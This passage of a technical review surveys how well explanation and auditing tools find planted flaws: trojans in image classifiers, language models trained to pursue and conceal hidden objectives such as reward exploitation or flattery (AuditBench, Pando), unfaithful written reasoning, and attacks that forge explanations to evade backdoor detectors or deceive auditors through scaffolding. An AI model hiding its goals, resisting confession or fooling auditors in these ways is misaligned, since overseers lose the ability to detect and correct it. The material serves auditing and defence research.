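| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the model that did not use it than in the model that did. Guided backpropagation would easily rank first in a test without clean models, but it also gave the clean models some of the highest scores.

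A heatmap can't highlight the tag in an image that doesn't contain it. The researchers therefore compared heatmaps of untagged images from flawed and clean models to see whether these could reveal the flaw, and concluded that they could not do so reliably. The hand X-ray heatmaps did differ for three of the four methods, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers' own scale classes as weak. But a user with one suspect model has no clean model to compare it with, and heatmaps from two clean models might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from flawed and clean models, and argues that some methods may be effective even when the flaw is unknown.

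The study then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models, again from 1 to 5. Half of the conditions warned them about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the researchers tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, and a method that lists the most influential training images. Median ratings were:

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
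|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. The warning probably helped because someone has to think of the right concept before TCAV can test it. Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, so people became unsure about the model but didn't reject it. The medians are rough measures, since people with a warning and no explanation rated the flawed model above the clean one.

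### Trojans in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans, another name for backdoors, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. There were four of each type:

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
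| Style | Redrawing the image in the style of elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | A fork in the photograph produces "cicada" | 31–43% |

Planting the flaws lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. The researchers first gave 16 attribution tools images that contained the patches and measured how well the tools' heatmaps matched the patches' locations. Most tools did little or no better than an edge detector, a simple program that highlights outlines without using the network.

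An auditor normally won't have images with the trigger, so the main test used nine feature synthesis methods, most of which build new images or patches that push the network towards a chosen output. If the network has learned to label images containing forks as cicadas, an image built to produce "cicada" might contain something like a fork. For each method, 100 people saw its results, and another 100 saw the results of all nine, making 1,000 participants. They chose each trojan's trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

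The best single method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time. No method worked for the style trojans. The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but people did better.

Even 49% probably overstates how well the methods would work in a real audit. They received the output that each trojan produced, which an auditor would have to find among 1,000 classes. The human judges chose from lists that always included the right trigger, and the survey included no clean network, so it did not test whether people could tell if a network contained a trojan at all.

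A competition the following year removed the list of options. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report the results for four secret natural-feature trojans in the same network. Here the entrants themselves had to name the triggers, by any means they liked:

| Entry | Trigger: spoon | Trigger: carrot | Trigger: chair | Trigger: potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
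| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

Two of the wrong guesses are understandable. The carrot trojan produced the answer "drum" and the plant trojan produced "punching bag", and a clean network might also associate "barrel" with the first and "boxing gloves" with the second. TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, the two entries that found all four triggers, both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which helps filter out such associations. A company that buys a modified version of a public model could do the same, but one that buys a model trained from scratch has no obvious clean model to compare it with.

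RFLA-Gen2 also set a new record on the original 12 trojans. The style trojans remained very hard to find.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

Tests on language models usually require finding more than the location of a trigger, because the planted flaw may be a goal or a habit that affects many kinds of conversation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from 2025, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it. The objective was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded the model's answers. Three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. Such a test is hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards.

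AuditBench replaces the human teams with an agent, a language model that plans and carries out an investigation by itself. Each of the 56 models it investigates has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to discourage the models from confessing. The agent could always chat with the model, and in each set-up it also had one additional tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

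| Additional tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Many generated texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Records of conversations by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

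The three best tools query the model in unusual ways without looking inside it. They needed a second model to generate many different prompts. When the agent had to write its own, the tools helped no more than ordinary chat. Making the model write the user's next message was especially useful for finding a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked there, which revealed whom the behaviour targeted.

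Tools that read or alter the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, helped with only some models. Where the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by about four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time following them up.

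AuditBench has a weakness that the sandbagging game did not. Every model in its main test has a planted behaviour, and an auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth is right. The results therefore show which tools help an auditor who already knows that something is wrong.

Some auditors look for hidden behaviours by changing the model instead of asking it questions. According to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a little further training on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out these behaviours even when nobody knows the trigger. The paper leaves comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

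### When a model's own reasons are false

An auditor can also ask a model for its reasons. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested how much tools help an auditor when those reasons are true, false or missing. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by applying hidden rules to ten pieces of information. A rule might depend only on the price and the colour. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third to give a false rule based on other information, and a third to give no reason.

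For each model, an agent saw ten decisions and had to predict 90 others. It had either no other help, the model's stated reasons, or the output of one tool that examined the network's internals. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly:

| Help for the agent | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
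| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's answers were truthful, asking it was the most effective method. When they weren't, only the gradient and relevance patching (a gradient-based attribution method) clearly helped. These two helped the agent more with identifying the information the model used than with predicting the model's decisions, because the agent still had to work out the exact thresholds in the rule. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label, and circuit tracing, which follows influences through the network, did not reliably beat ten plain examples. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from most of the unsuccessful tools mainly reflected which piece of information each score described, whether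 or not the decision depended on it.

Their results also include a program with no access to the network's internals or the model's reasons. It predicted each decision by a majority vote among the decision trees that fitted the ten examples. For the models that gave false reasons, it predicted 78.5% of decisions correctly, almost as many as relevance patching. The program's design relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which real auditors would not know. As in the experiments on spurious features, knowing what kind of flaw to look for helped about as much as a good explanation.

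### Hints planted in the question

Other experimenters plant a hint in the question instead of changing the model. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question but switches to B when the experimenter adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model's written reasoning argues for B on the merits and never mentions the professor, the reasoning omits the reason for the change. Turpin and colleagues popularized these tests in 2023 with evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful in this way.

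These tests also need controls. A model may mention a hint that had no effect, and a model trained to always mention hints would do well on a test that counted only omissions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore include cases where the hint agrees with the answer the model would give without it. They ask the model whether removing the hint would change its answer, then remove it to check, rather than searching the reasoning for a mention of the hint.

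Models can learn to do better on such tests, but the improvement may be narrow. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 percentage points on tests with planted hints, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. A model that has learned to report suggestions from professors may still omit many other influences. Karvonen and colleagues got broader improvements by training on varied, natural examples. Their models got better at predicting the effects of changes to a prompt, including the removal of hints, even though the training did not include hints. Training models to explain their behaviour in free text worked less well, and the explanations misled strong readers with details that were stated confidently but often wrong.

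### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, or different in other ways. Casper and colleagues (2023) concede that trojans tend to create a strong link between trigger and output, so finding them may be much easier than real debugging. If so, a tool's failure is more informative than its success, because a tool that misses an obvious flaw is unlikely to find a subtle one.

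The most direct evidence on language models comes from a study by Karvonen and colleagues, who looked for odd behaviour in models that nobody had tampered with. In one case, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused it. The researchers collected many such cases and asked an agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations had all succeeded in earlier tests with planted flaws, but here they gave the agent no advantage over reading the conversation. This held for two models under study and for agents from three companies.

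They suggest a plausible reason. A planted quirk shows up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned. The cause of a natural error is often already in the prompt, and the agent needs to know that this part of the prompt caused the error. The tools' outputs almost never stated such a link. But the study changed the task as well as the origin of the flaw, since predicting the effect of an edit is different from discovering a hidden objective. The result is therefore strong evidence against assuming that success with planted flaws carries over to natural ones, but weaker evidence that the tools would miss a natural hidden objective.

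A tool's success rate can also depend on how researchers plant a flaw and train the model not to confess it. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for behaviours planted with documents and protected by the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% for the same behaviours planted with conversations and protected by the stronger training. A company that tested a tool only on the easier models could greatly overestimate how well it works.

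Planting a flaw can also damage the model, which makes the flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two models that showed a planted behaviour equally often, about 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. The logit lens, which translates activations in a network's middle layers into words, produced more words related to the planted behaviour in the undamaged model. Across 19 models, its success correlated with the model's general knowledge (ρ = 0.76). The sample is small, but the result means that some tools may have failed in earlier tests because researchers had damaged the models. Models from Pando were also damaged. Some that had learned only to answer yes or no gave no reason when asked, which makes questioning look less useful than it would be with a normal model.

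Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted flaw still resembles the original in knowledge, conversation and reasoning. They also suggest blending its weights with the original's to repair some of the damage caused by planting the flaw, though too much blending would remove the flaw itself.

Researchers can also make the rest of the model more realistic. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) plants three kinds of flaw in the output of models trained on real patient data. Such models have natural irregularities, so an auditor has to distinguish the planted flaw from these. The researchers fixed the rules for judging the auditor's reports before the first run, so they could not read a vague report and then decide to count it as a hit.

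## Attacks on the explanations themselves

In most of the tests on image classifiers above, researchers planted a flaw but did not try to hide it from the heatmaps, whereas a real attacker would. Researchers have forged explanations by changing the input, the training data, the model or the software around it. Two defences that caught ordinary backdoors failed against attackers who planned for them. The best-tested remedy so far, adversarial training, was designed to protect predictions rather than explanations.

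### What attackers change and what they want

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by what the attacker controls and what the attacker is after. Their 2024 paper treated poisoned training data as one way of changing a model. Noppel's 2026 dissertation makes it a category of its own, which gives four:

| The attacker changes | Example for a malware detector | Usual constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Adds code to one app | The app must still work |
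| The training data | Submits misleading apps to a public collection | The victim decides how to train |
| The model | Sells a detector with altered weights | Accuracy must look normal to the buyer |
| The whole system | Runs the detector and writes its explanations | Predictions must look normal to users |

The list isn't quite a ranking by strength, because someone who runs the whole system can overwrite every explanation but cannot tamper with another company's training data.

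The attacker's goals concern two outputs, and the attacker may want to change or preserve each one:

| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation stays the same** | No attack | Disguise: malware passes as harmless and nothing in the explanation looks odd |
| **Explanation changes** | Misdirection: the verdict is right but the reasons are false | Dual attack: both the verdict and the reasons are false |

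An attacker may try to change the explanation to a fixed picture or list, to anything far from the original, or to something computed from the original, such as its inverse. A prediction has only a few possible wrong answers, but an image explanation has a value for every pixel, so a defender is unlikely to guess which false explanation to expect.

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) covers more than 50 papers and lists ten common attack types. One of them, called trust manipulation, changes only the explanation, not the data or the model, as Lakkaraju and Bastani did with their summaries of the bail model.

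### How much an explanation may change

A claim that explanations are robust has to settle which pairs of inputs it covers and how far the explanations of each pair may differ. Noppel arranged the possible answers in a hierarchy. A claim may cover:

- all pairs of inputs;
- pairs at most $\varepsilon$ apart;
- pairs that receive the same prediction;
- pairs that are at most $\varepsilon$ apart and receive the same prediction.

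For the pairs it covers, the claim may require one of three things of the explanations $E(x)$ and $E(x')$:

$$E(x) = E(x'), \qquad d\big(E(x),E(x')\big) \le \delta, \qquad d\big(E(x),E(x')\big) \le K\,d(x,x')$$

Here $d$ is a distance, and the comparison ignores differences in overall scale. The last condition, called Lipschitz continuity, limits how much the explanation can change in proportion to the size of the change in the input, and $K$ is the Lipschitz constant.

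Combining four choices of pairs with three conditions gives twelve notions of robustness. Noppel dismisses three as too strict to be useful: that all explanations be identical, that all explanations be similar, and that all inputs of one class share an explanation.

Some notions imply others. Suppose the Lipschitz constant is 0.5 and the attacker can move the input by at most 0.1. Then

$$d\big(E(x),E(x')\big) \le 0.5 \cdot d(x,x') \le 0.5 \cdot 0.1 = 0.05$$

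so the explanation can change by at most 0.05. The reverse doesn't hold. An explanation that jumps by 0.04 when a feature crosses some threshold respects the cap of 0.05. But two inputs on either side of that threshold may be only 0.001 apart, and the explanation then changes 40 times as much as the input.

Even if each feature's importance can change by at most 0.05, two features at 0.52 and 0.48 can still swap ranks. An analyst who looks only at the top of the list could then see a different feature there.

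A Lipschitz bound for nearby inputs can also extend to distant ones. Suppose the explanation changes by at most half the distance between inputs up to 0.1 apart. Two inputs 0.3 apart can be connected by three steps of 0.1. Each step changes the explanation by at most 0.05, so the total change is at most 0.15, which is still half the distance. The argument needs intermediate inputs, which Drebin's binary features don't provide. It can also fail if the bound covers only inputs with the same prediction, since the straight path may cross into another class.

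The right notion of robustness depends on the attacker, and Noppel shows that defending against one can help another. A guarantee limited to inputs with the same prediction doesn't protect against a dual attack, which changes the prediction. A guarantee for all nearby inputs limits the dual attacker but helps an attacker who wants to change the prediction and keep the old explanation, because it requires the explanation to stay almost the same. Requiring explanations to change visibly whenever the prediction does would instead suit a dual attacker who merely wants the explanation to be wrong. A vendor who advertises "robust explanations" should therefore say which of these attackers the product resists.

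In a few cases, a defender can prove a limit on how much an attacker can change an explanation. The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within each of its linear regions, so a defender can compute a ball around the input that fits inside its region, and an attacker confined to that ball cannot change the gradient. Another technique averages over noisy copies of the input and guarantees, with high probability, that at least a certain number of the top features will remain among the top features. Extending both kinds of guarantee beyond gradient-based methods is an open problem, according to Noppel.

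### Manipulated inputs and the role of curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration of such an attack in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. They searched for a barely visible change to one image that would give it the explanation of another while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. In one example, an altered photograph of a dog produced the heatmap of a cat. They tested six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, on 100 randomly chosen images each.

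The forged heatmaps closely resembled their targets. The network's classification didn't change for any image, and its outputs typically changed by about a thousandth. The researchers also produced a heatmap that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Results were comparable for three other network designs and a second dataset.

The attacker in these experiments could use the network's internals in computations, which someone who can only submit images cannot do. A defender could not detect the tampering by monitoring the model's predictions, because the predictions and even the probabilities stay the same.

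This is possible because all the inputs that receive the same output form a surface, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. The attacker moves the input along this surface, which keeps the output constant. The gradient hardly turns if the surface is nearly flat, but a tiny step can change its direction considerably if the surface bends sharply.

With two features, the surface is a curve. A step along a circle turns the gradient by the length of the step multiplied by the curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius. A step of 0.1 therefore turns the gradient by 0.01 radians (about half a degree) on a circle of radius 10, and by 2 radians (about 115 degrees) on a circle of radius 0.05.

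Dombrowski and colleagues prove the general version for networks that use Softplus, a smooth substitute for the ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely Softplus resembles a ReLU. If $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs on the same surface, and $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then under mild conditions

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p,p_0)$$

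where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature in the neighbourhood, $d_g$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. This is a Lipschitz condition in which curvature supplies the constant. The distance along a crumpled surface can be much longer than the straight line between two inputs, so images that look alike may still have very different explanations.

The bound also suggests that the defender can leave the classifier unchanged and compute the explanation from a copy that replaces each ReLU with a Softplus with small $\beta$. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slope of a Softplus changes gradually. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the Softplus slope rises from 0.27 to 0.73 if $\beta$ is 10, but only from 0.475 to 0.525 if $\beta$ is 1.

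Smoothing the network brought back the original heatmaps of the manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed method directly, but Dombrowski and colleagues found it substantially harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but typically needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. However, the explanation now describes the smoothed network rather than the one in use, so a defender who lowers $\beta$ too far could get a very stable explanation that doesn't match the deployed model.

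Developers can instead smooth the network itself. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that explanations became more robust when the network used Softplus, when training penalised large weights, or when it penalised the network's second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. In an example that combined all three, explanations stayed fairly steady while those of an ordinary network varied strongly. However, the test of the second-derivative penalty used random changes to the input, whereas a deliberate attacker would search for the most damaging change. Second derivatives also take a lot of computation for inputs with many features, so developers have to approximate them.

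### Manipulated models and the defences they defeat

Forging explanations one input at a time is slow. In Noppel's test, preparing ten small images took about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card. An attacker who supplies the model can avoid this delay by training it in advance to give a chosen prediction and explanation whenever an input contains a trigger.

Noppel built such backdoors into a network that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The original network classified 91.9% of the test images correctly. In the version that disguises the attack, accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 90.9% and 91.9%, and the trigger produced the attacker's prediction at least 99.8% of the time. The explanation for an image with the trigger looked much like the explanation for the same image without it.

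SentiNet and Februus, the two detection tools that such models evaded, both start from a heatmap made with Grad-CAM. SentiNet cuts out the regions the heatmap marks as important and pastes them onto clean images. If they force the same prediction everywhere, they probably contain a trigger. Februus erases the most important region and has a generative network fill the gap. The tests show how completely both depend on the heatmap:

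| Measurement | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor that also forges the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the trigger and the region SentiNet cut out (1 is perfect) | 0.62–0.74 | 0–0.01 |
| Accuracy in separating triggered from clean images, using SentiNet's measurements | 99–100% | 56–65% |
| Attack success before Februus | 100% | 99.9% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9–100% |

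Random guessing would tell triggered images from clean ones 50% of the time, and with only 80 test cases, the lower figures in the second row are hard to distinguish from chance. Februus also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about seven percentage points and gave no protection against the stronger attacker.

These results depend on an attacker who controls the whole training process. That is realistic for a company that downloads a model or outsources its training, but much less so for one that trains its own. Explanation-based defences may still be useful, since both tools worked well against attackers who ignored explanations.

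Noppel then attacked an Android malware detector, a neural network that used Drebin's features. It was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The trigger was a few features that don't affect how an app works. When an app contained the trigger, the network was meant to classify it as harmless, and the explanation was meant to list ten features that are common in harmless apps.

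The model classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless, and the list of reasons matched the attacker's list 99.9% of the time. For one app, the original explanation first listed permission to draw over other apps and a reaction to software being removed. With the trigger, it first listed permission to check the network connection, which many harmless apps request.

The attack was less successful on apps without the trigger. Their top-ten lists overlapped by only 88% with those of the original detector, and the share of flagged apps that were malicious fell from 66% to 57%, although this varied considerably between the ten runs. A buyer who had the original detector could notice the difference, but most buyers would not have it. The detector was also mediocre before the attack, missing 30% of the malware.

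Simple countermeasures worked poorly. Adding noise to images ruined ordinary accuracy well before it disrupted the trigger. Accuracy began to fall at a noise level of 0.25, while the attack's success began to fall only at 2.5. SmoothGrad slightly weakened a backdoor designed for plain gradients, but a backdoor designed for SmoothGrad worked as well as before.

Using several explanation methods is more promising. A backdoor that forged one method's explanations usually failed to forge the others', although it did carry over between two closely related methods. Baniecki and Biecek likewise describe averaged explanations as less susceptible to manipulated inputs. The protection lasts only while the attacker doesn't know which methods the defender uses, because Noppel also trained a single model to deceive three methods at once, though in one version its accuracy on images with the trigger dropped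 to 80%.

### Poisoned data

Many companies train their own models but collect data from strangers, so it matters whether an attacker can forge explanations through data alone. The backdoors just described are very hard to plant this way. Noppel reports an experiment in which the attacker could alter all of the training data but not the training process. The attacker had to optimise each batch of examples separately, taking about 100 steps per batch. The attack sometimes worked, but changing the order of the batches or the model of graphics card was enough to stop it. The random cropping and flipping that developers routinely apply to images also hindered it. An attacker who contributes a small share of a dataset and knows nothing about the victim's hardware would have little chance of success.

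Explanations from LIME and SHAP are easier to corrupt this way, because these methods look at the model's probabilities while users mostly look at its decisions. Suppose two detectors each flag an app exactly when it contains feature 1, and feature 2 never affects a decision. They give these probabilities of malware:

| Features in the app | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.01 |
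| Feature 2 only | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Both detectors flag an app that scores above 0.5, so they make the same decisions. If LIME gives the four cases equal weight, its linear model for detector A assigns feature 1 a weight of 0.80 and feature 2 a weight of 0. For detector B, the weights are 0.50 and 0.48, so the irrelevant feature looks almost as important as the decisive one.

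Noppel and co-workers exploited this gap to hide important features, make a biased model look fair, and shift importance away from a trigger. They succeeded on photographs and on a table of criminal justice records, including with poisoned data alone. Training a model on clean hardware with honest staff therefore doesn't guarantee that its LIME explanations are sound.

In what Noppel calls a composite attack, a data contributor plants an ordinary backdoor by poisoning 1% of the training data, then slightly adjusts each triggered image to hide the trigger from the heatmap. The parts of the image that Grad-CAM scored above half the maximum covered 95% of the trigger without the adjustment and 5% with it.

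The second step required access to the trained model. When the researchers tried the same images on other models with the backdoor, the false predictions still appeared at least 99.8% of the time, but the forged explanations did not. Keeping a model's weights secret may therefore protect its explanations better than its predictions, at least against this attack. The attacker also found it harder to forge the heatmap in parts of the image that had to stay unchanged, such as the area around the trigger.

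### Manipulated systems

A company that explains its own decisions can hide a biased model without making subtle changes to pixels or weights. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used that difference in an attack they called scaffolding. The system recognises which queries come from the explanation method and sends them to an innocuous model, while real customers get decisions from the biased one.

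As Noppel points out, this attack leaves the original predictions unchanged, because the original model still makes them. An auditor who compares decisions before and after the change finds no difference, but the explanation accurately describes a model other than the one making those decisions. The attack relies on distinguishing real data from altered copies, so copies that resemble real data more closely should make the attack harder. Baniecki and Biecek list more focused sampling among the defences, but it would not help against an operator who replaces the explanation after computing it.

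In another version, the company trains several fair-looking models and, for each customer, reports the explanation from whichever one agrees best with the biased model's decision. Each explanation is then true of some model and fits the decision the customer received. Anders and colleagues proved that an owner can always find a model that makes the same decisions but gives a different explanation. An outside auditor who sees only decisions and explanations would struggle to catch an owner who manipulates explanations, whatever method the owner claims to use.

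### What adversarial training protects

Adversarial training can be extended to include attacks on explanations and penalise the model when its explanations change. Noppel extended three established training methods, PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, in this way and compared the extensions with the originals. All the tests used CIFAR-10 and Grad-CAM, and the attacks changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker had complete knowledge of each model and tuned the attack to it.

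One of the attacks was designed to change the prediction and turn the heatmap into a square. Seven people judged whether example heatmaps were close enough to the target, and the researchers used their answers to set the threshold for a successful forgery. Without a defence, the attack changed every prediction and forged 99% of the heatmaps.

The original methods, which ignore explanations, turned out to protect them well. When an attacker left the prediction alone and tried only to forge the square, none of the forgeries succeeded against models trained with any of the three. The extensions did no better overall and sometimes much worse, depending on the attacks used in training. The table shows how two of them performed against the attack on both outputs:

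| Attacks used in training | Extended PGD-AT: predictions still right | Extended PGD-AT: heatmaps forged | Extended TRADES: predictions still right | Extended TRADES: heatmaps forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prediction, ignore the explanation | 28% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Change the prediction, keep the explanation | 37% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Keep the prediction, change the explanation (two versions) | 0% | 97–100% | 3–15% | 0–1% |
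| Change both (two versions) | 26–28% | 1% | 29–31% | 0% |

With extended PGD-AT, training against attacks that changed only the explanation gave almost no protection, even for explanations, while training against attacks on the prediction protected both predictions and explanations. Noppel says the reason is unclear. Curvature is a plausible reason, because a model that resists small changes may need a smoother output, which has a steadier gradient. But Grad-CAM also depends on the network's internal activations, so the theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues isn't enough to confirm this.

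The defense also worked well against target heatmaps the defender had not expected. Models trained to resist attacks that highlighted the left half of the image also resisted attempts to highlight the right half, and vice versa.

One pass through the training data took 91 to 96 seconds with the original methods and 589 to 607 seconds with the extensions, because forging explanations takes many more steps than changing predictions. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by 5 to 21 percentage points. Two alternatives, CRC and ATEX, stabilise explanations without training on worst-case attacks. Neither stopped the forgeries, and ATEX took 757 seconds per pass, longer than the extensions. The comparison may be unfair to ATEX, since the only published settings were for a different network design.

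Noppel also checked whether the defended model's explanations still resembled the original model's on clean images, which several earlier studies had not done. The original training methods changed the heatmaps only slightly, so they didn't achieve stability by making every heatmap the same.

For a developer with a limited budget, the evidence favours ordinary adversarial training, but that evidence comes from one explanation method, one small network design and one set of tiny photographs. Attackers change the input to a malware detector in very different ways. The defence also protected the explanations better than the predictions. An attacker could still make the model misclassify well over half of the images, so a user might see a stable heatmap beside a wrong prediction. Adversarial training relies on an honest developer, so it does not protect a customer whose supplier planted the backdoor.

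### What explanations give away

Attackers may also use accurate explanations to copy the model, reconstruct typical training examples, or find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference). Noppel lists what explanations leak as an open question, and suggests that outsiders might also infer a model's design or how many networks a system contains.

Copying is easiest to analyse for a linear detector such as Drebin. Someone who could submit any combination of its features and see only the score would need roughly 545,000 queries to copy it, one for each weight plus one for an empty app. If the detector also returned its full gradient, a single query would reveal every weight, and any constant term could be calculated from the score.

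A network with ReLUs reveals less per query, because each gradient describes only one linear region. In the toy detector that counts text-message calls and network addresses, the gradient at an input with two calls doesn't show that the first call mattered. An attacker copying the model would also need to query the other region, and a large network has far too many regions to query them all.

This suggests that faithful explanations leak more when they are also detailed. An explanation that never changes gives no information to someone copying the model, and a false one may mislead them as well as the customer. But two equally faithful explanations can reveal very different amounts. Drebin's list of reasons is exact but omits the features an attacker would want to add, while the full gradient is just as exact and reveals them all.

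A faithful explanation can also leak information about the training data. Models are often more confident about examples they have memorised, and when a model is very confident, the gradient of its probability is close to zero. An unusually small gradient might therefore be a sign that a record was in the training data. If the system already reports its probabilities, an attacker can see the confidence directly, and the gradient may add little. A fair measurement of leakage has to compare an attacker who sees explanations with one who sees only the outputs and can make the same number of queries.

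An unfaithful explanation can also leak training data. A method that shows the training images it ranks as most influential discloses those images even if the ranking is wrong. A hospital could reasonably withhold such explanations and still publish attributions.

The natural defence is to limit detail, for example by listing only the top few features or rounding their scores. Auditors, however, need the full detail, because a model may use a prohibited feature that ranks low. The model's owner could give accredited auditors the full explanation and customers a short one, but customers would then have to trust that both came from the same model.

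## How security analysts and researchers use and evaluate explanations

Security staff differ from the students and online workers who took part in most of the experiments above. They work under time pressure, most of the alerts they check are false alarms, and they are held accountable for their mistakes. Researchers have rarely tested explanations on them. Recent surveys and field studies provide good evidence of what security staff want from explanations, but little evidence of whether explanations improve their decisions.

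### Designers, analysts and attackers read the same explanation

*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023) reviews how security researchers use explanations. The team searched scientific databases and conference proceedings, mainly for peer-reviewed work published since 2014, read more than 300 papers and selected 75. At least two of the seven researchers examined each paper. They chose papers to represent each problem area, so their percentages describe the selected papers, not the whole field.

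Readers of explanations can be sorted into three groups. Model users, such as malware analysts, act on a model's output. Model designers build the model and check that it works. Adversaries use explanations to plan attacks, or attack the explanations themselves.

Most of the research (58%) aimed to help model users, but only 14% of cases included a user study, with a median of eight participants. That is roughly six to eleven papers, depending on whether the 14% is of all 75 papers or only those meant for users. Researchers tended to measure properties such as fidelity and speed instead. Nadeem and colleagues add that evaluation criteria for security, including the six by Warnecke and colleagues, rarely consider usability. In 17 papers, the researchers didn't say whom the explanations were for, and in six they assumed that the designer and the user were the same person.

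An example in the review shows why that assumption is a problem. Nadeem and colleagues trained a detector on public recordings of network traffic, some of it from computers infected with malware. SHAP showed that the detector relied heavily on when a connection started and on its source port, a number that the sender's operating system usually assigns arbitrarily. Both happened to correlate with infection in this dataset. The detector gave one harmless connection a 65% probability of being malicious, but when the researchers moved its start time back by four weeks, the detector gave it a 94% probability of being harmless.

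A designer can act on this by removing the two features and retraining. After this change, balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on malicious and on harmless traffic, fell from 86.4% to 74.4%. The researchers count this as an improvement because the higher figure depended on accidental patterns in the dataset. An analyst sorting alerts can't retrain the detector. The explanation gives the analyst a reason to distrust it, but doesn't help establish whether a particular computer is infected. That requires knowing who owns the computer and whether it contacted an address with a record of attacks.

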